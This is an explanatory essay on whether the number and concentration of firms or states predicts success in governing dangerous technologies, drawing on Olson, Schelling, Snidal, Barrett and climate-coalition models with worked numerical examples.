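# Number and concentration of key actors as a predictor of governance success

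## The claim and how to count the actors

Scholars of international cooperation often explain the success or failure of governance by the number of parties and how unequal they are in size. For a dangerous technology, the claim is that a few firms or states are easier to bring under common rules than many. The usual examples are the first states to hold nuclear weapons and the few companies that made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that damaged the ozone layer. A governance regime is the set of rules, institutions and enforcement that states or firms use to limit a technology or its harms. A key actor is a firm or state whose refusal to take part would defeat the regime's purpose.

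The claim has a strong form and a weak one. In the strong form, a small number of key actors makes success likely, so someone who knew only the count could forecast the outcome fairly well. In the weak form, a small number helps, other things equal. If two technologies are equally hard to give up, equally easy to inspect, and involve parties equally hostile to each other, the one with fewer makers is more likely to end up under control. A run of failures among small groups would refute the strong form. The weak form is much harder to refute because real cases never differ in only one respect. It is also less useful, since a factor can help and still have little effect compared with the others.

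### Who has made the claim

Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, argued that the prospects for cooperation among states "diminish as the number of players increases", for three reasons. First, having more parties makes it harder to find a common interest and negotiate over it. Second, a larger group is more likely to include a government that cares little about the future, cannot control its own bureaucracy or cannot tell cheating from compliance. Third, punishment becomes harder, because a party that abandons the agreement to retaliate against one cheat hurts everybody who kept to it. Oye contrasted the Cuban missile crisis, which two governments had to settle, with the summer of 1914, when several were involved.

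That contrast shows how loosely people use the word "few". Oye uses the crisis of 1914, which depended on about half a dozen states, to illustrate the difficulty of large numbers. Naím's *Minilateralism* (2009) treats 20 as a small number. It proposes giving up on agreements among nearly 200 countries and inviting "the smallest possible number" that could make the largest difference: about 20 for climate change (the top 20 polluters emitted 75 per cent of greenhouse gases), 21 for nuclear proliferation, and about a dozen for African poverty. The World Economic Forum's *What is 'minilateralism' and why is it on the rise?* (2026) gives as its example an even larger group, the First Movers Coalition, whose more than 100 members promise to buy low-emission goods. Nobody can test a claim about small numbers that covers both two governments and a hundred companies until it specifies a definite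 number.

Keohane's *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982) describes the theory of hegemonic stability, which holds that regimes are strong when power is concentrated in one dominant state and collapse when power is scattered. The theory draws on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that actors that are large relative to their group have more reason to provide what the whole group needs. Keohane thought the theory was incomplete because it addresses the supply of regimes but not the demand for them. It also doesn't explain why regimes change some time after power does, why some outlast others in the same field, or why they were so much more extensive in the 1980s than in the late nineteenth century, when Britain supposedly led. These are real difficulties for the strong form, but the weak form can still hold despite them.

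Large groups have also had defenders. Kahler's *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992) recounts that the United States after 1945 favoured governance by many states, with low barriers to joining, partly because bilateral deals seemed to give powerful states more leverage over weak ones. Naím's own evidence includes a large-group success, the 1994 agreement that 123 countries negotiated to create the World Trade Organization.

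Having fewer negotiators does not reduce the number of key actors. In *Rational Design*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) treated the number of actors as a condition that an institution's designers face, and membership as something they choose. They expected states to restrict membership when rules were hard to enforce, but all three case studies that examined this expectation contradicted it. One reason is that an agreement may solve nothing if it leaves out a state that causes the problem, such as Germany when its factories dump chemicals into a river that the Dutch use downstream.

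### Public goods and free riding

Most versions of the claim rest on the idea of a public good, a benefit that nobody in the group can be kept from enjoying, even if they did not help provide it. Free riding is enjoying such a benefit while leaving others to provide it. In 1740 David Hume gave the example of two neighbours who share a waterlogged meadow. They can agree to drain it because each knows the other's mind and sees that the project will end if he stops digging. A thousand owners would probably never drain theirs, because they would struggle to agree on a plan and each would look for an excuse to "lay the whole burden on others".

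The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, which quotes the passage, lists three conditions that together create the temptation to free ride. What each member receives depends mainly on what the others contribute; a member probably gives up more by contributing than they get back from their own contribution; and one member's choice has little effect on whether the others contribute. The last condition most plainly fails in the meadow with two owners, because if one neighbour stops contributing, the other does too, and neither can free ride.

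With dangerous technologies, the contribution is usually restraint. Every country benefits if the others stop making an ozone-destroying chemical, but each would rather keep its own factories open. Some governance problems lack this structure. When countries only need to agree on the same technical standard, nobody gains by holding out, and having many participants mostly just makes meetings harder to organise. The claim about numbers is strongest where restraint means giving something up and its benefits go to everyone.

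### Number and concentration

Concentration is the share of output or capability held by the largest actors, and it differs from the number of actors. An industry with fifty firms can be very concentrated if two of them make nearly everything.

The simplest measure is the combined share of the largest four actors. It is easy to read, but it leaves out how the four divide their share and what the rest of the field looks like. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) takes in both. It is the sum of the squared shares of all actors:

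HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives large actors more weight. The HHI is 1 when one actor holds everything and approaches 0 when many small actors hold equal shares. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the effective number, the number of equal-sized actors that would produce the same concentration. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties*, the political scientists Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera devised this measure in the 1970s to describe how fragmented a party system is.

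If five producers have shares of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent, the squares of those shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.0225, 0.01 and 0.0025, which add up to an HHI of 0.285. The effective number of producers is 1 divided by 0.285, or about 3.5. Twenty equal producers each contribute 0.05 squared, or 0.0025, for an HHI of 0.05 and an effective number of 20.

For n actors, the HHI equals 1/n plus n times the variance of their shares, so it depends on both the number of actors and how unequal they are. For the five producers, the number of firms contributes 0.20 and the inequality of their shares contributes the remaining 0.085. An industry can therefore become more concentrated because it loses firms or because its largest firms gain share.

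| Shares | Actors | Largest four | HHI | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5% | 5 | 95% | 0.285 | 3.5 |
| Twenty at 5% | 20 | 20% | 0.05 | 20 |
| Three at a third each | 3 | 100% | 0.333 | 3.0 |
| One at 57%, 22 at just under 2% | 23 | 63% | 0.333 | 3.0 |
| Four at 17.5%, thirty at 1% | 34 | 70% | 0.126 | 8.0 |
| One at 55%, three at 5%, thirty at 1% | 34 | 70% | 0.313 | 3.2 |

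No single figure can replace both the count and the shares. In the last two rows, the number of actors is the same and the largest four hold the same 70 per cent, yet one field is as concentrated as eight equal actors would be and the other as three. The effective number can also hide differences, since it is 3.0 both for three equal rivals and for one very large actor with 22 small ones. A negotiator would find these very different problems, and an inspector would have three producers to visit in the first case and 23 in the second.

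Competition authorities use the same index on a scale of 0 to 10,000. The US Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), calls a market highly concentrated above 1,800 points (0.18 on the scale used here). Such a market is as concentrated as one with fewer than about 5.6 equal-sized firms. Officials use the threshold to help judge whether a merger would give firms too much market power, and it was not meant to mark the point at which an industry becomes governable.

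Shares are also a poor guide to who is a key actor, because that depends on the harm. Emissions add up, so a country with 0.1 per cent of the total can stay outside a climate agreement without ruining it. A single nuclear weapon can destroy a city, so a state with five warheads matters a lot even though its share of the world's arsenal is tiny. When one failure is enough to cause disaster, the number of capable actors is a better guide, and a high HHI can be falsely reassuring.

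### Which unit, and which stage

Counting actors requires first deciding what an actor is. When sulphur from power stations in the American Midwest falls as acid rain in Canada, the two governments are the actors in any negotiation between them, but the American regulator deals with many companies and the inspector with every chimney. The right unit can be states, firms, plants or users, depending on who signs the rule and who has to change behaviour. The choice can also change the kind of problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, climate change is a free-rider problem among nations, which persist through time, but apparently not among individuals, because people who are old and rich today pass most of the harm to those who come later.

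Measured concentration also depends on whether a bloc such as the European Union is counted as one actor or as its separate members. Suppose two states each hold 30 per cent of some activity and a bloc of ten equal members holds the other 40. The HHI is 0.34 and the effective number of actors is 2.9 if the bloc counts as one, but 0.196 and 5.1 if its members count separately.

It also complicates one of the few attempts to apply the index directly to governance. *How long is the head table?* (2019), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, calculated the HHI of countries' contributions to eight problems of global cooperation, using, for example, each country's share of carbon dioxide emissions. Concentration was high in competition policy and banking regulation, where cooperation had gone relatively well, and very low in migration and internet regulation, where it had failed. Bruegel rightly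 called this "obviously no proof", since eight fields are very few and they differ in the actors' preferences as well as their number. The EU also counts as one actor in the two successful fields, whereas its members count separately for migration, so part of the gap reflects how far Europe had already integrated. This doesn't explain all of it, because trade also scores low even though the EU counts as one actor there. The result is consistent with the weak form of the claim but can hardly support the strong one.

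A technology also passes through several stages, and the number of actors can differ enormously between them. A device might have fifty million users, two thousand shops that sell it, forty factories that assemble it and three companies that make a component it cannot work without. A consumer agency would count fifty million actors, while an export-control office would count three. CFCs similarly had few makers and users everywhere. A chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers that controlling them controls every later stage. It remains one only as long as nobody can make the component elsewhere or design the device to work without it.

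The count also depends on the stage in artificial intelligence. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the cost of training limits how many actors can build the most advanced models, but reproducing and deploying existing capabilities is cheaper and getting easier, which increases the number of relevant actors. Limiting what the next generation of models can do therefore involves fewer actors than limiting misuse of the last one.

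### What counts as success

"Success" can mean that the parties reach an agreement, that they obey it, that it lasts, or that the harm falls. Writers on the subject switch between these meanings, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases succeeded in the first sense. By Naím's count, 184 countries had ratified it by 2009, but many signatories had missed their targets, the United States had not joined, and world emissions kept rising.

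Researchers on environmental regimes make similar distinctions. *Multiple Measurement of International Regime Effectiveness* compares the ozone and climate regimes by scoring each on output, outcome and impact, which are roughly the rules a regime produces, the behaviour that follows and the effect on the problem. Kalfagianni and Young (2022), in *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, reviewed 147 articles and stressed that governments go on pursuing their own interests after they sign, which is one reason the rules in use often differ from the rules on paper. Durability should be listed separately, because a regime can work well for ten years and then lose an essential member.

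Having few parties does not necessarily help with all four. Two governments may reach a deal quickly, but either can end it by leaving, whereas an agreement among forty may survive a departure. A few producers may obey their agreement perfectly while newcomers outside it supply the market, so the harm does not fall. Harm can also fall for reasons unrelated to the rules, such as a safer substitute becoming cheaper.

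The number of actors could affect governance in at least five ways. A large actor has more incentive to restrain itself because it keeps more of the benefit. Bargaining is easier with fewer parties because they have fewer conflicting demands to reconcile, and inspection is easier because there are fewer sites to watch and fewer places to hide. Entry by outsiders is a fourth factor, since a small group stays small only while others cannot acquire the technology, and the group's restraint may give them a reason to try. Finally, a few large firms or states may have the power to block rules. Two companies with most of an industry's profits can organise against a regulator far more easily than two thousand small ones, so concentration can prevent an agreement from being written even though it would make one easier to enforce.

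## Why one or two large actors may act when many small ones do not

The idea that a large actor has more reason to restrain itself comes from Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that the temptation to free ride often stops people from acting on a shared interest, contrary to what social scientists of the time commonly assumed. Whether anyone contributes depends on how much of the benefit the contributor receives.

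### When one actor pays for everyone

Let V be the total value of the public good to the group, C the cost of providing it, and F the fraction of the value that goes to one particular actor. That actor's benefit is F × V, so it gains by paying the whole cost itself if

F × V > C, which is the same as F > C/V.

Suppose the good is worth 100 and costs 20. An actor with 25 per cent of the benefit receives 25, so it is 5 better off even if it pays the full cost alone. An actor with 10 per cent would receive 10 and lose 10. The threshold is a 20 per cent share, regardless of how many other actors are in the group.

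An actor that pays for the good alone will usually provide too little of it. If the amount can vary, an actor that receives a quarter of the benefit will stop when the next unit costs more than a quarter of its value to the group. The group would benefit from more units until the next one cost as much as its full value. Provision stops earlier when the largest actor's share of the benefit is smaller.

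Olson sorted groups into three types. In a privileged group, at least one member would gain from a collective good even after paying its full cost, so the good will probably be provided without any organisation. In an intermediate group, no member would gain by paying the full cost, but there are few enough members for each to notice whether another is contributing. A member who considers stopping has to allow for the others stopping too, and the group may or may not provide the good. A latent group is so large that one member's contribution makes no noticeable difference to the others. It provides nothing unless someone adds a "selective incentive", a reward or punishment that depends on whether the individual member contributed, such as compulsory union membership.

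Even a privileged group can fail to act. If four states each have 25 per cent of the benefit, any of them would gain 5 by acting alone but 25 if one of the others acted first, so all four may wait. Olson thought they were unlikely to keep making this mistake forever, but even a temporary delay matters if the harm is quick or irreversible. A group with one large member and many small ones avoids this problem because everyone knows who has to act.

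### The smallest group that gains

If ten equal actors share the same benefit, each receives 10. One who pays the whole cost alone loses 10, and two who split it break even. Three who split it pay about 6.7 each and gain about 3.3. If a hundred equal actors share the benefit, each receives 1, so twenty who split the cost break even and twenty-one come out slightly ahead.

Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied either-or choices in which each person does better by not cooperating, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. He used the letter k for the smallest number of people who gain by cooperating when nobody else does, even though they may resent the free riders, who gain more. Schelling assumed identical people, but the political scientist Russell Hardin later worked out the case of unequal ones. In a passage quoted in Böhmelt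 and Pilster (2011), *Zur Problematik kollektiven Handelns*, Hardin suggested that the size of the whole group may matter less than the smallest subgroup that would gain by providing the public good even if nobody else helped. This subgroup is now known as the k-group.

To find k, one ranks the actors by their share of the benefit and adds up the shares from the largest down until the sum exceeds C/V. If the shares are equal, k rises in proportion to the number of actors, but if they are unequal, small actors may never enter the sum. The distribution of shares therefore matters more than the number of actors. For example, a hundred actors, one of which has 25 per cent of the benefit, have a k of 1, while ten equal actors have a k of 3.

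The table below applies this to several distributions, for a good worth 100 that costs either 20 or 75.

| Shares of the benefit | Actors | Effective number | k at a cost of 20 | k at a cost of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three at a third each | 3 | 3.0 | 1 | 3 |
| One at 57%, 22 at just under 2% | 23 | 3.0 | 1 | 11 |
| Four at 17.5%, thirty at 1% | 34 | 8.0 | 2 | 10 |
| One at 55%, three at 5%, thirty at 1% | 34 | 3.2 | 1 | 10 |
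| Ten at 10% | 10 | 10.0 | 3 | 8 |
| A hundred at 1% | 100 | 100.0 | 21 | 76 |

When the good costs little relative to its value, one large actor is enough to provide it. When it costs more, an actor with 57 per cent needs ten of the 22 small actors to join, whereas three equal actors need only agree among themselves. Both groups have the same HHI, so a negotiator can't use it to work out how many actors must sign.

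These are shares of the benefit, whereas figures on concentration usually record shares of output, which can be very different. A company that makes 40 per cent of a harmful chemical would bear 40 per cent of the lost sales if world production stopped, but it would receive almost none of the benefit to public health. A large country would receive a good deal of that benefit. The argument therefore fits large states better than large firms, unless something else, such as a profitable substitute, gives the firm a reason to stop. Output also matters less for a state than it seems. A state that produces twice as much gives up twice as much by stopping but also prevents twice the harm, so its incentive to stop depends on how much of that harm it would have suffered itself.

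Whether a k-group gains from cooperating also depends on what outsiders do. Schelling contrasted whaling captains who want a lighthouse with captains who want to limit the catch. The lighthouse needs only enough contributors to keep each one's share of the cost small, because ships that don't pay can use the light without dimming it. With a catch limit, if enough outsiders hunt freely, the captains who hold back will not gain from doing so, however many they are. Olson found the same problem among firms that restrict output to raise a price. A single firm that refuses can expand until it has taken the whole gain, so nearly all must take part, and each can demand a high price for joining. A ban on a dangerous product resembles the lighthouse if outsiders cannot expand production and the catch limit if they can.

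### Why the largest member pays most

Olson's second result is what he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. In the first example, the actor with a quarter of the benefit pays 20 and keeps a net 5, while the others receive 75 without paying. The same thing happens when members can buy different amounts of the good. The largest member benefits most, so it buys the most. Each smaller member then already has more than it would have bought for itself, so it buys none.

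Threats do little to change this. The large member can threaten to provide less unless the others contribute, but they have little reason to believe the threat because the large member would suffer most if it followed through. Olson suggested that this could help explain why large countries seemed to bear disproportionate shares of the cost of NATO and the United Nations. He also conceded that the largest member will not usually bear the entire burden, because a member that has already paid a great deal values its remaining income more, and members that have received the good free have more left to spend on it.

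### Whether one dominant state is necessary

A regime that depends on a single actor seems likely to end when that actor declines. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger drew this conclusion about the world economy in 1973, writing that stability required "one stabilizer". *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) traces the theory of hegemonic stability to this argument and to two periods of unusually open trade, under British dominance in the late 1800s and American dominance in the mid-1900s.

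*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) separated two versions of the theory. In the benevolent version, the dominant state provides the good and the others free ride. In the coercive version, it makes them contribute. Both versions assume that the issues at stake are public goods and that states cannot act collectively. Snidal thought the second assumption likely to fail, in which case a k-group may provide the good. Suppose the cost is again 20, and the leading state has 40 per cent of the benefit while no other state has more than 12 per cent. The leader's share then falls to 18 per cent and two rivals' shares rise to 15 per cent each. None of the three would now act alone, but any two would gain by acting together. If they can watch each other and bargain, the good survives and more than one state contributes to it. In Snidal's own models, a hegemon's decline could even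 leave states better off as a whole, with the gains distributed in a preferable way.

Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, accepted that a hegemon's decline need not end cooperation, but judged Snidal's argument for this ill-founded and built a different model to support the claim. Other critics doubted that a dominant state would be benevolent, since it is also best placed to exploit weaker states. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replied that concern for its long-run reputation could deter such a state from doing so.

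In the later model by Stone and colleagues, the leading state decides how much effort to demand from other states, knowing that some will stay out if it asks too much. As the leader weakens, more states generally take part, but each contributes less. A very large leader gathers a small coalition whose members each contribute a lot, and it is more inclined to build institutions. Cooperation therefore does not seem to require Kindleberger's single stabilizer, although its absence may change how much each party contributes.

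### When larger groups do better

Olson also claimed, much more broadly, that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". Later theorists have shown that this is false as a general rule, and *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* reports that laboratory groups of up to 100 people provided a public good much as small groups do. The theoretical objections change different parts of Olson's original set-up.

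Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, distinguished benefits that members must divide from non-rival ones, where one member's enjoyment takes nothing from another's. If the benefit is divided, every newcomer shrinks the existing shares. If it is non-rival, a newcomer leaves the others' benefit intact and may contribute something. The total then depends on how far the others cut back in response. It rises if the good is "normal", which here means that a member cuts back by less than one unit for each unit that others add. Suppose one person alone would provide 10 units, and each member cuts back by half a unit for each unit the others provide. Two people then provide 6.7 each, or 13.3 in total, and ten people provide 1.8 each, or 18.2 in total. The larger group can still fall further short of the amount that would be best for it, because every additional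 beneficiary makes a larger supply worthwhile.

*The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) argues that the effect of group size depends on how a good's cost changes with the number of users. Its example of a good whose cost rises with the number of users is a set of shared computer terminals at $500 each. If half the members want to work at any time, a department of ten needs five terminals and a department of a hundred needs fifty. One extra terminal improves a member's access by a tenth in the small department and a hundredth in the large one. A member would therefore buy one only if they valued full access at more than $5,000 in the small department or $50,000 in the large one. Olson's claim that larger groups are less likely to provide a collective good holds in this case. But many goods, such as a bridge or a campaign for a new law, cost the same however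 many people benefit.

For goods of that kind, a larger group is more likely to contain someone willing and able to pay. Suppose one computer user in a hundred would pay the whole fee for connecting their institution to an academic network. The chance that at least one such person exists is about 10 per cent among ten users, 63 per cent among a hundred, and close to certainty among a thousand. The number of contributors needed can also fall as the group grows. Oliver and Marwell imagined a $125 software package and users willing to give $5 on average, with a few willing to give much more. The smallest number of users who could cover the price was 15 in a group of 100, 9 in a group of 1,000 and 7 in a group of 10,000. Larger groups have this advantage only if the cost hardly rises with the number of beneficiaries, members differ in how much they can or will give, and large contributors can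 find one another. The result is consistent with the k-group argument, since a few large contributors still contribute most of what is needed.

Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled groups competing for a prize, where a group's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's total effort. They assumed that each further unit of effort costs a member more than the last, as it does when people give their time. If a group doubles in size and its members must divide the prize, each has half as much to win. When the cost of effort rises with the square of the effort, each member's effort also falls by about half, before rivals react, and the group's total effort stays the same. When the cost rises with the cube, each member's effort falls by only about 30 per cent, so the total increases. Larger groups win more often when the cost rises faster than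 the square of effort, even if the prize is entirely private. When the cost rises more slowly, they still win more often if a large enough part of the prize is non-rival. Olson's result is certain only when effort has a constant marginal cost and the prize is fully private.

Constant costs are most plausible for organisations that can pay with money instead of time. Esteban and Ray therefore expected narrow lobbies in fights over tariffs and taxes, and concentrated industries find it easier to organise against rules for the same reason. In their model, a larger group can win more often without its members being better off, because each member receives less when the prize is fully private.

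These objections have less force against the claim about dangerous technologies because each new maker of such a technology is one more party that has to restrain itself, whereas a new member of Oliver and Marwell's group only uses the good. The total sacrifice that restraint requires therefore rises with the number of makers, and Oliver and Marwell agree with Olson under that condition.

The other reason is that all three objections enlarge a group by adding people who bring their own resources, whereas concentration often concerns how a fixed total is divided. Suppose a country cuts its emissions by 10 million tonnes for its own benefit, and the cost of each further tonne rises steadily from zero. Now split it into two equal countries, each with half the factories and half the harm. Each stops when another tonne costs half as much as the last tonne the undivided country cut. Each therefore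 cuts 2.5 million tonnes, for a total of 5 million. The total falls because each new government ignores the harm its emissions do to the other country, even though nobody has become poorer or less capable.

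## How many parties an unenforced agreement can hold

Both halves of the divided country would gain if each promised deeper cuts, but no court could hold them to the promise. An agreement between states usually has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no party gains by leaving or breaking it, even without an outside authority to enforce it. The obvious way to achieve this is for each party to threaten to stop cooperating if another does.

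In theory, the threat of losing future cooperation can sustain an agreement among any number of parties. Suppose every country follows a strategy called Grim, in which it cooperates until anyone defects and then defects forever. A country considering cheating must weigh one period's gain against the permanent loss of everyone's cooperation. If it cares enough about the future, it won't cheat, however large the group is. Game theorists call such results folk theorems, and they seem to contradict Olson's and Oye's view that cooperation becomes harder as numbers grow.

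In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) resolved the contradiction by asking whether the countries would carry out the threat. Governments can meet again after a breach, and if cooperation has collapsed, all of them, including the ones that were cheated, would do better by restarting it. A country that expects this can cheat and wait to be forgiven. The threat is therefore credible only if the punishers, as a group, prefer punishing the cheater to forgiving it immediately.

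### When punishment costs the punishers too much

In Barrett's model, N identical countries each choose whether to cooperate. If z of them cooperate, a defector gets bz and a cooperator gets −c + dz, where c is the cost of cooperating, and b and d are the benefits each cooperating country provides to a defector and to a cooperator, respectively. Each country always does better by defecting, but every additional cooperator raises the group's total payoff.

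Barrett replaced Grim with a milder strategy called Getting-Even. A country that cheats once must then cooperate alone for one period while the other N − 1 defect. Each punisher gets b in that period, because only one country is cooperating. If the punishers forgave the cheat and went straight back to full cooperation, each would get −c + dN. They will therefore punish only if

b ≥ −c + dN, which is the same as N ≤ (b + c)/d.

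Each punisher gets b regardless of the group's size, but the amount it gives up by punishing grows with each extra member. Barrett also showed that letting only some countries punish would not raise the limit.

| b, d and c | Countries | Each gets by punishing | Each gets by forgiving | Is the threat credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 and 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| 3, 3 and 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | No |
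| 2, 3 and 10 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Just |
| 2, 3 and 10 | 6 | 2 | 8 | No |
| 1, 1 and 149 | 150 | 1 | 1 | Just |
| 1, 1 and 149 | 151 | 1 | 2 | No |

The limit is two countries with the first set of payoffs, four with the second and 150 with the third. The second set meets Barrett's assumptions only when there are six or seven countries, so full cooperation is impossible with those payoffs. Two countries are within the limit whatever the payoffs, but three may be too many.

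It follows that an agreement among all N countries holds only if each country's gain from full cooperation, −c + dN, is no larger than b, the benefit a free rider gets from one other country's cooperation. The 150 countries in the table stay together, but each gives up 149 to end up 1 better off. With the first set of payoffs, 150 countries would each gain 446 from full cooperation, but an agreement could hold no more than two of them. Barrett writes that the international system is least able to sustain cooperation "when cooperation is needed most".

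The gain from cooperating can be small even when the public good is very valuable. Barrett thought this was true of the ozone layer, because every industrial country would have wanted to ban ozone-depleting chemicals even if no other country banned them.

The model supports the weak form of the claim about numbers, since for given payoffs a smaller group is more likely to be within the limit. It counts against the strong form, because the limit can be 2 or 150 depending on the payoffs, and someone who knows only the number of parties can't tell what the limit is. Barrett also confined the theory to states. Firms that may lawfully cooperate can sign a contract and enforce it in court, so the limit doesn't apply to them.

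Barrett argued that a treaty that deters countries from leaving will also deter them from secretly cheating, because the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, considered cheating the harder problem, because members reduce their own efforts when a country openly stays out, but a cheat goes on enjoying those efforts until somebody notices. Barrett's conclusion depends on countries being extremely patient and able to see what all the others do. Harstad's view seems safer for a technology that a state can develop in secret. In Harstad's model, poor monitoring may force the parties to settle for smaller commitments.

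### Why standard models stop at three countries

In most later models, countries choose how much to cut their emissions, and the members of an agreement set their cuts to maximise their joint welfare. An agreement is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Harstad worked through a simple "linear-quadratic" version, in which damage rises in proportion to total emissions and the cost of cutting rises with the square of the cut.

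In convenient units, each of m members cuts m − 1 units more than it would alone. This extra cut costs the member (m − 1)²/2, after subtracting the benefit to itself. The member also receives m − 1 from each of the other m − 1 members, so its net gain is (m − 1)²/2. If it leaves, it avoids the whole cost, and each remaining member reduces its extra cut by only one unit, to m − 2. The leaver then gains (m − 1)(m − 2).

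| Members | Gain from staying | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 72 |

With three members, each is indifferent between staying and leaving, and with four, each would rather leave. If three of ten countries sign, each member gains 2 and each outsider gains 6, for a total of 48, compared with 405 if all ten cooperated. The harm done by each unit of pollution cancels out of the calculation, so an agreement on a catastrophic pollutant can hold no more members than an agreement on a mild one.

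*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of this family typically predict two or three members, and at most four when benefits and costs are both quadratic. Actual treaties often have many more members, a mismatch the economists Charles Kolstad and Michael Toman named the "paradox of international agreements".

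Part of the explanation may be that the result depends heavily on its assumptions. In *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, Karp and Sakamoto (2018) varied how steeply the cost of cutting emissions rises. If the cost rises faster than the square of the cut, only two countries join, but as it gets closer to rising in proportion to the cut, nearly all of them do. They also showed that cooperation isn't always smallest when it is most valuable. But *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025) found Barrett's gloomy pattern in a numerical climate model, where the stable coalition shrank as temperatures rose and the threat of a climate tipping point strengthened free riding.

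The result also assumes that a country that leaves expects everyone else to stay. Suppose instead that it anticipates further departures. In Harstad's example, each member of a group of five gains 8. If one leaves, the remaining four are unstable, so another will leave too, and the first country will gain only 6 from outside a group of three. It does better by staying, so a group of five is stable. By the same reasoning, so are groups of eight and some larger sizes. If countries expect any departure to destroy the whole agreement, as one older branch of the theory assumes, even universal membership can last.

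### Ways to hold more countries together

Trade penalties on non-members, like those in the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, make free riding more expensive. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) found that without penalties, only climate coalitions that cut emissions very little were stable, whereas small tariffs on non-members could sustain a large coalition with substantial cuts.

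What a climate club can achieve depends heavily on its founding members. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) models a club that trades freely among its members and puts tariffs on everyone else. If the European Union and the United States founded it, every country would join at a carbon tax of up to $53 a tonne, and world emissions would fall by 18.6 per cent. With China as a third founder, the tax could rise to $89 and emissions would fall by 28 per cent, about two-thirds of the cut that the best possible global policy would achieve. A few large economies could bring in all the others because access to their markets is worth so much. Taxing imports according to their carbon content, without using tariffs to press countries to join, delivered only 3.4 per cent of the possible improvement.

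These tariffs partly avoid Barrett's credibility problem, because the model sets them at the level most profitable for members, so punishing outsiders doesn't require a sacrifice. The model also allows outsiders to retaliate with their own tariffs. But it starts with a club already in place, and Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl (2021), in *Climate clubs*, thought clubs with penalties would be the hardest kind to create. They expected high carbon tariffs to be more likely to provoke retaliation or legal challenges than to attract large emitters.

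A minimum-participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough countries have ratified it. If it requires every country to ratify, none can stay out and still benefit from the others' efforts. But this works only if the countries that have ratified are willing to give up the treaty when one is missing. Suppose five countries have Barrett's first set of payoffs and one refuses to join. The other four would get 8 each by going ahead and nothing by giving up, so their threat to give up would not be credible. Barrett noted that most treaties end up with more parties than their clauses require, which suggests that the clauses mainly help countries to coordinate.

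Side payments help when countries differ. A country will stay out if joining would cost it 10 and bring it 4. But if others would gain 20 from its membership, they can pay it 7 and everyone is better off. Harstad's review cites work in which very unequal countries could not form a large coalition without transfers, but also work in which transfers led to higher emissions. Governments also find large payments to foreign states hard to defend at home. Grabisch and colleagues found that a charge for leaving could enlarge the stable coalition, although someone would have to collect it from a country that no longer wanted to belong.

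The length of an agreement can also deter free riding. A country that has invested in clean technology can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press it to cut more at the next negotiation. Countries that expect this invest too little when a new negotiation is near, which economists call a hold-up problem. Battaglini and Harstad (2016), in *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, showed that this problem can discourage countries from staying out. If one country stays out, the others may sign only a short agreement, hoping to bring it in next time. Investment then falls, and the absent country suffers from the extra emissions too. If it joins, they all sign a long agreement and avoid that harm.

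The members will choose the short agreement only if the missing country is worth waiting for, and in a very large group one more member may not be worth the wait. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) also found that if a cheap technology pays off quickly enough, countries have no reason to hold back investment before a negotiation, and the coalition is small again.

In Karp and Sakamoto's model, a large agreement can form and last without penalties or long commitments. Countries keep abandoning small, weak agreements until a large one happens to form, then keep it because reopening talks would probably bring back a weak one. This works only if they think success is possible but not easy, since a country sure of another good agreement would leave this one hoping to free-ride on the next. The model counters the claim that large agreements are impossible, but it is little help in forecasting because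 the same number of countries can succeed or fail depending on what they believe.

### Small clubs and universal treaties

Victor (2006), in *Toward Effective International Cooperation on Climate Change*, started from the political scientist Arild Underdal's "law of the least ambitious program", a pessimistic view of what nations can agree on when all must consent. To address this, Victor proposed limiting the main climate agreements to the countries that matter most.

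Falkner (2015), in *A minilateral solution for global climate change*, found proposals for clubs of two to twenty members. The case for such clubs rests partly on the early rounds of trade talks after 1945, in which a small group of large economies bargained in private. It also rests on the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, where two weeks of negotiation among all countries failed and a few leaders, including those of the United States, China and India, then agreed on a short political statement. It fell far short of the treaty many had hoped for, and a smaller meeting doesn't change what the largest emitters want. Falkner and colleagues made a similar point about the Major Economies Forum, whose 17 members never agreed on emission cuts. They argued that clubs of the most powerful countries usually settle on the lowest common denominator because those countries are seldom the most ambitious.

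A shallow agreement among many countries can be better than a deep one among a few. In Harstad's example, members can agree to give each other's welfare a weight w of less than 1 when they set their cuts. The largest stable group then has 1 + 2/w members. A weight of 1 gives the familiar three countries, and a weight of 0.1 gives 21. Each member's extra cut is 2 units in both cases, because the larger membership offsets the lower weight. Each of the 21 gains 38, while each of the three gains 2. If 21 countries could sustain a weight of 1, they would gain 200 each.

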